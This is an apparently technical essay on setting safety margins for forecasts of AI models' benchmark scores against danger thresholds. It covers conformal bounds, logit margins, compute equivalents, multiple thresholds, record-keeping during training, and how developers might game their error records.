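Subtracting 0.6 logits divides the odds of a correct answer by 1.8. A fixed margin in percentage points would work badly because the 14.6 points that suit a 50% threshold would put the limit for a 10% threshold below zero, and no forecast could fall below that. On a multiple-choice test, the developer should correct the scores for guessing before converting them to logits. A score of 0 or 100% has no finite logit, so the test also needs enough questions of suitable difficulty to avoid such scores.

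As with any conformal bound, the 95% is an average over possible records. With 19 errors, the chance that the true coverage is below 90% is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%. With 59 errors and m set to the largest, the developer could be 95% confident that the true miss rate is at most 5%, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Kaur uses the same arithmetic to show that it takes 299 harmless responses in a row to be 95% confident that the harm rate is at most 1%.

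### Converting the margin into compute

If a score rises by s logits for each tenfold increase in compute, a margin of m logits is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(m/s). With m = 0.6 and s = 2, that factor is 10^0.3, or about 2. The developer in the example should therefore treat the threshold as crossed if the forecast score at twice the planned compute reaches it.

The table compares this margin with a fixed fourfold interval of effective compute, like the one Anthropic used to decide when to retest its models.

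| Logits per tenfold increase in compute | Margin of 0.6 logits, as compute | Fourfold interval, in logits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10× | 0.36 |
| 2 | 2× | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.4× | 2.4 |

If a score rises by 2 logits per tenfold increase in compute, the fourfold interval is twice as large as the measured margin. On a task that improves slowly, the interval is smaller than the margin and would not cover some past errors. A fixed multiple of compute makes sense if forecasts of the compute at which a score will rise tend to be off by about the same factor on every task, while a fixed number of logits makes sense if forecasts of the score itself tend to be off by a similar amount. A developer can convert its past errors into both units and use the one in which they vary less from task to task.

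A developer that relies on its last test result until the next test must also allow for improvement between the two. If the score rises by 2 logits for each tenfold increase in effective compute, it can rise by 1.2 logits while effective compute grows fourfold. If forecasts over a fourfold increase miss by up to 0.6 logits, the developer needs a margin of 1.8 logits. For a 50% threshold, the last measured score would have to be below 14%.

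### When there are only a few past forecasts

Few developers will have 19 comparable forecasts. Suppose one has five, with errors of −4, −1, 0, 4 and 6 points. The largest, 6 points, gives an upper bound with only 5/6 (83%) coverage. To get a 95% bound, the developer has to assume a shape for the distribution of errors. If it assumes that they are normal, the bound is:

m = ē + t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

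The mean error ē is 1 point, the standard deviation s is 4, and n is 5. The one-sided 95% value of t is 2.13, so the margin is m = 1 + 2.13 × 4 × 1.095, or about 10.3 points. With this margin, a forecast of 39.7% or higher counts as crossing a 50% threshold.

The table shows how the bound changes with the number of forecasts if the mean and standard deviation stay the same.

| Past forecasts | 95% bound, assuming normal errors | Coverage of the largest error, without that assumption |
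|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.9 points | 67% |
| 3 | 14.5 points | 75% |
| 5 | 10.3 points | 83% |
| 10 | 8.7 points | 91% |
| 19 | 8.1 points | 95% |

Extending the record from two forecasts to five cuts the margin by two-thirds, while extending it from ten to 19 barely changes the margin, so even a short record is worth keeping. But five errors are too few to tell whether forecast errors are normally distributed, and they may not be on tasks where accuracy rises sharply, because most errors there may be small and a few very large and positive. A margin based on a record with no such rise would be far too small.

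A developer can get more forecast errors from a ladder of runs it already has by forecasting the larger runs from the smaller ones. One model's errors on five benchmarks can't replace errors from five separate forecasts, and neither can the scatter of small runs around their own curve. Bryant and Liu apply the ladder method to forecasts of loss. They sort the runs by compute, fit the curve to the smallest 40%, and forecast the rest. They then raise the cutoff by 5 percentage points at a time until it passes 85%, refitting and recording the errors each time. Because they keep the errors' signs, they can set separate upper and lower limits. A safety margin needs only the limit for models that turn out better than forecast, which for loss is the lower one.

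They illustrated the method with seven larger runs that used 1.7 to 5.4 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The standard Chinchilla law forecast higher losses than these runs reached, which is the dangerous direction of error because lower loss means a better model. The method gave that law a wider interval than it gave the more accurate laws, so the width reflected how well each formula extrapolated. However, the method forecasts the same large runs repeatedly from overlapping sets of small ones, so a hundred recorded errors contain much less information than a hundred separate forecasts would. The extrapolations are also much shorter than the hundredfold one that a developer may need.

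### Adjusting for extrapolation distance

Past forecasts often extrapolated over different distances, so a single margin for all of them would be too wide for short forecasts and possibly too narrow for long ones. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) found that a uniform margin had a similar effect on the boxes that vision software draws around objects. It made the easy boxes too large and could still leave the hard ones too small.

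*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Image Regression Models* (2026) describes a remedy called scaled conformal prediction. To apply it to score forecasts, the developer would choose a number u for each extrapolation distance, proportional to the error it expects at that distance. It would then divide each past error by the u for its distance, find the upper bound of the scaled errors, and multiply that bound by the u for the new forecast's distance.

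The textbook prediction interval gives one possible choice for u. For the invented ladder of five runs between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP, the square root in the formula is 1.67 at 10 times the compute, 2.19 at 100 times and 2.76 at 1,000 times. If the 19 past forecasts all extrapolated tenfold, the 0.6-logit margin grows as follows.

| Extrapolation distance of the new forecast | Margin in logits | 50% threshold treated as crossed at |
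|---|---|---|
| 10× | 0.60 | 35.4% |
| 100× | 0.79 | 31.3% |
| 1,000× | 0.99 | 27.1% |

The average coverage stays valid only if the scaled errors are comparable, so the developer has to be right about how quickly errors grow with distance. The textbook formula may understate this growth. In Li and Liu's forecasts of Delphi's loss, the average error was about five times as large at 10²³ FLOP as at 10²², while the values of u above rise by only about 30% for each tenfold increase in compute. A developer should check its choice of u against forecasts at several distances, and use a u that grows faster if errors in the long forecasts are larger than u implies. If the new forecast extrapolates further than any in the record, its value of u is also extrapolated.

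### Several thresholds at once

A model usually has to stay below several thresholds, such as those for cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated research. If a developer tests ten thresholds at an α of 5% each and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one miss can reach 40%.

The simplest correction divides α by the number of thresholds. The chance of at least one miss can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so ten thresholds at 0.5% each keep the total at or below 5%, even if the errors are correlated. But an α of 0.5% requires 0.995/0.005 = 199 past errors for each threshold. Assuming normal errors reduces the number required, but the smaller α still increases the margin. With 19 past forecasts, lowering α from 5% to 0.5% multiplies the part of the margin above the mean error by about 1.7.

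A developer that has forecast all ten scores for each past model can do better. For each model, it divides each of the ten errors by the typical error for that test and takes the largest result. It then ranks these largest scaled errors and uses their upper bound for all ten thresholds. Nineteen past models are enough for 95% joint coverage, because the new model can miss a threshold only if its largest scaled error exceeds the largest in the record.

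The joint correction is right when one decision depends on all the thresholds, such as whether to start a training run at all. If each threshold triggers its own safeguards, and a miss on one doesn't make a miss on another worse, the developer can choose a separate α for each threshold based on the consequences of errors at that threshold.

### Keeping the record during and after training

A margin is only as good as the record behind it. A developer could maintain one like this:

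1. Before training, publish the forecast, the data and code that produced it, the margin, α, and the action that will follow if f + m reaches T.
2. At checkpoints chosen in advance, test the partly trained model and refit the forecast.
3. Recompute m at each checkpoint from past forecasts made at the same stage of training.
4. Test the finished model and add its error to the record, whatever the result.
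5. After a change of recipe, widen the margin or stop relying on the forecast.

Published proposals cover parts of this. The closest is *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes requiring a US regulator's approval before any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer would forecast its model's benchmark scores at several checkpoints and give a tolerance range for each. If a score fell outside its range, the developer would have to revise its later forecasts. If the revised forecasts were significantly higher, it would also have to strengthen safety and security, and in extreme cases the regulator could pause training.

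The proposal relies on incentives to keep forecasts accurate. A developer that forecasts too high a score pays for unnecessary safeguards, and one that forecasts too low a score risks a pause. The proposal also calls for safeguards strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than expected. Developers would justify their tolerance ranges with data and arguments, but the proposal doesn't explain how to calculate those ranges from past errors.

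METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies that trail the leading developers, also uses forecasts to limit training. The developer fits scaling laws to estimate how much compute would take its models past each threshold. Before each increase in scale, the developer writes a safety case stating how far it can scale, and a third party must approve the case. The developer must halt training if it goes further than the approved case allows. The template mentions a safety margin but gives no rule for its size.

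Howe's forecasts of when very small models would learn an ability are the most complete example of the scoring steps, and he recorded both his failed and successful predictions. We derived the rule f + m < T, its link to how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm, and the recalculation of m at each stage of training by combining standard methods. No developer or regulator has tested them as a safety rule.

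A checkpoint from partway through training usually scores worse than a finished model trained with the same compute. Bryant and Liu avoid this by branching off from the main run at several points and lowering the learning rate on each branch, as at the end of normal training. Each branch's result is then comparable to a finished run's, and the main run continues unaffected.

Suppose a forecast extrapolates 100-fold from the ladder to the target run and predicts a score of 33%, against a threshold of 50%. With the margins in the table above, the limit is 31.3%, so the developer can't rely on the forecast when it starts the run. After the first 10% of the training compute, the remaining extrapolation is only tenfold and the limit rises to 35.4%. If the updated forecast is still 33%, the developer can now rely on it.

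Repeated checks give the developer several chances to clear a model by luck. If passing any one of three checks is enough for clearance, the developer should divide α by three, which gives 1.7% per check and requires at least 59 past errors for each stage. Checks that can only withdraw an earlier clearance don't need this correction.

### When to suspend reliance

A change of recipe may produce errors unlike any in the record. If the chance of this is r, and α′ is the miss rate otherwise, the total miss rate could be as high as:

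r + (1 − r) · α′

To keep the total at 5% when r is 2%, the developer has to lower α′ to about 3.1%, which takes at least 32 past errors. If r is 5% or more, no margin calculated from the record can keep the total at 5%, and the developer should stop relying on the forecast until it has results from the new recipe.

This gives a practical test for choosing between a wider margin and no margin. A minor change to the training data might leave r at 1% or 2%, while a company's first large-scale use of reinforcement learning would put it far above 5%.

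Howe's experiments show that a well-calibrated warning can fail when the training process changes. In one experiment, he used 466 runs of simple networks that suddenly learn to generalize long after memorizing their training examples. The forecaster with the fewest false alarms on ordinary runs typically gave 10,400 steps of warning. It stopped working when he changed the training process, because the change disrupted the signals it relied on. A low false-alarm rate under one training process is therefore weak evidence that a margin will work under another.

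Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, suggests a broader response modeled on bank regulation. Regulators would track how fast capabilities are rising across the industry and require larger safety buffers when progress speeds up. His buffers are extra testing, audits and limits on deployment, but a regulator could apply the same idea to score margins. For example, it might require all developers to recheck their records when several developers' scores exceed their forecasts in the same quarter.

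### If the margin is too wide

Critics could object that margins based on measured forecast error would be so wide that nearly every model would trigger the rule. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly notes that setting a compute threshold below the current frontier is the most cautious choice but may burden developers unnecessarily.

The drawback of a wide margin depends on how early it makes a developer act. In the example with 2 logits per tenfold increase in compute, the margin is a factor of 2 in compute, or less than four months of progress at the ninefold annual growth in effective compute that Anthropic treats as normal. On a task that gains only 0.6 logits per tenfold increase, the same margin in logits is about a year of progress, which is much harder to justify if safeguards are expensive.

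A developer can reduce the cost by responding in stages. Suppose a miss costs 100 units, an extra round of tests costs 1, and pausing the run costs 25. The cost formula gives an α of about 1% for testing and 20% for pausing. If forecast errors are normal with a mean of zero and the 95% bound is still 0.6 logits, the margins are 0.85 logits for testing and 0.31 for pausing. For a 50% threshold, the developer would start extra tests at a forecast of 30% and pause at 42%. Most false alarms would then lead only to more testing.

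Sometimes the margin will be too wide for any forecast to pass. With two past errors and a bound of 31.9 points, even a forecast of 0% plus the margin would exceed a 30% threshold. That is the right result, because two errors are too few to justify relying on the forecast. The developer would have to test the model directly or prepare as if it will cross the threshold.

### If developers choose the record

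A developer that selects which past forecasts to count can make the margin almost as small as it likes. Suppose it has made 30 forecasts and reports only the 19 with the smallest errors. The largest reported error is the 19th smallest of 30, so a new error has a 19/31 chance, or 61%, of being no larger. A reader who assumed that the developer had made only 19 forecasts would calculate the chance as 19/20, or 95%.

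A developer gains nothing by biasing every forecast equally. If it adds 0.5 logits to every forecast, every past error falls by 0.5 and so does the margin m, so f + m stays the same. The developer gains only if it biases some forecasts and not others. For example, it could inflate the forecasts for unimportant runs, which would cut the margin from 0.6 logits to 0.1, and then make an honest forecast for a run near the threshold. A 50% threshold would then count as crossed at a forecast of 47.5% instead of 35.4%. The developer should therefore publish the code that produces its forecasts and use the same code for every run.

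Banks had a similar opportunity when regulators let them calculate their capital requirements with internal models. Mehta describes how they chose favorable assumptions, and how regulators responded with a floor that keeps a bank's own figure for risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of the standard figure. He recommends a standard calculation for AI buffers too, with third-party audits and publication of both the standard figure and the developer's own. For forecast margins, the standard figure could be calculated from the pooled errors of all developers. If the pooled margin were 0.8 logits, a 72.5% floor would prevent any developer from using a margin below 0.58 logits.

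### What a forecast margin can't correct

The rule limits the chance that a test score will reach a threshold, but it can't make the test a good measure of danger. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that some systems, such as those trained on specialized data, might have dangerous capabilities despite poor scores on general benchmarks. A developer could forecast such a system's benchmark score perfectly and still miss the danger. The developer would need a better test, because a wider margin would not fix this problem.

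A weaker version of the problem arises when the test is relevant but doesn't bring out the model's best performance. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can't establish upper limits on what a model can do. A developer can partly allow for this by adding the gain it expects from better elicitation to its margin, though the actual gain might be larger. In the example from SWE-bench Verified, a better scaffold added 1.21 logits. With that gain and a forecast margin of 0.6 logits, the developer would treat a 50% threshold as crossed once the forecast reached 14%.

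Thresholds can be uncertain as well. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most capability thresholds in Anthropic's framework at the time had no numerical definition. A developer can't subtract a margin from a threshold such as the ability to "significantly enhance" cyberattacks until someone has defined it as a score.

If experts can give a range for that score, the developer can include their uncertainty in the margin. Suppose they place the threshold at 50% with a standard deviation of 0.4 logits, meaning it is probably between 31% and 69%. A forecast margin of 0.6 logits corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.365 if errors are normal with a mean of zero. If the two uncertainties are independent, the combined standard deviation is √(0.365² + 0.4²) = 0.54 logits, and the 95% margin rises from 0.6 to 0.89 logits. The developer should then treat the threshold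 as crossed at a forecast of 29% instead of 35.4%. If the experts already set the threshold low to be cautious, adding this margin would count their caution twice.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends agreeing on thresholds when designing an evaluation rather than debating them once results come in. The margin should also be agreed at that stage. If a developer can raise T after seeing a high forecast, it can cancel the whole margin in the example by raising T by 0.6 logits, without manipulating its error record.
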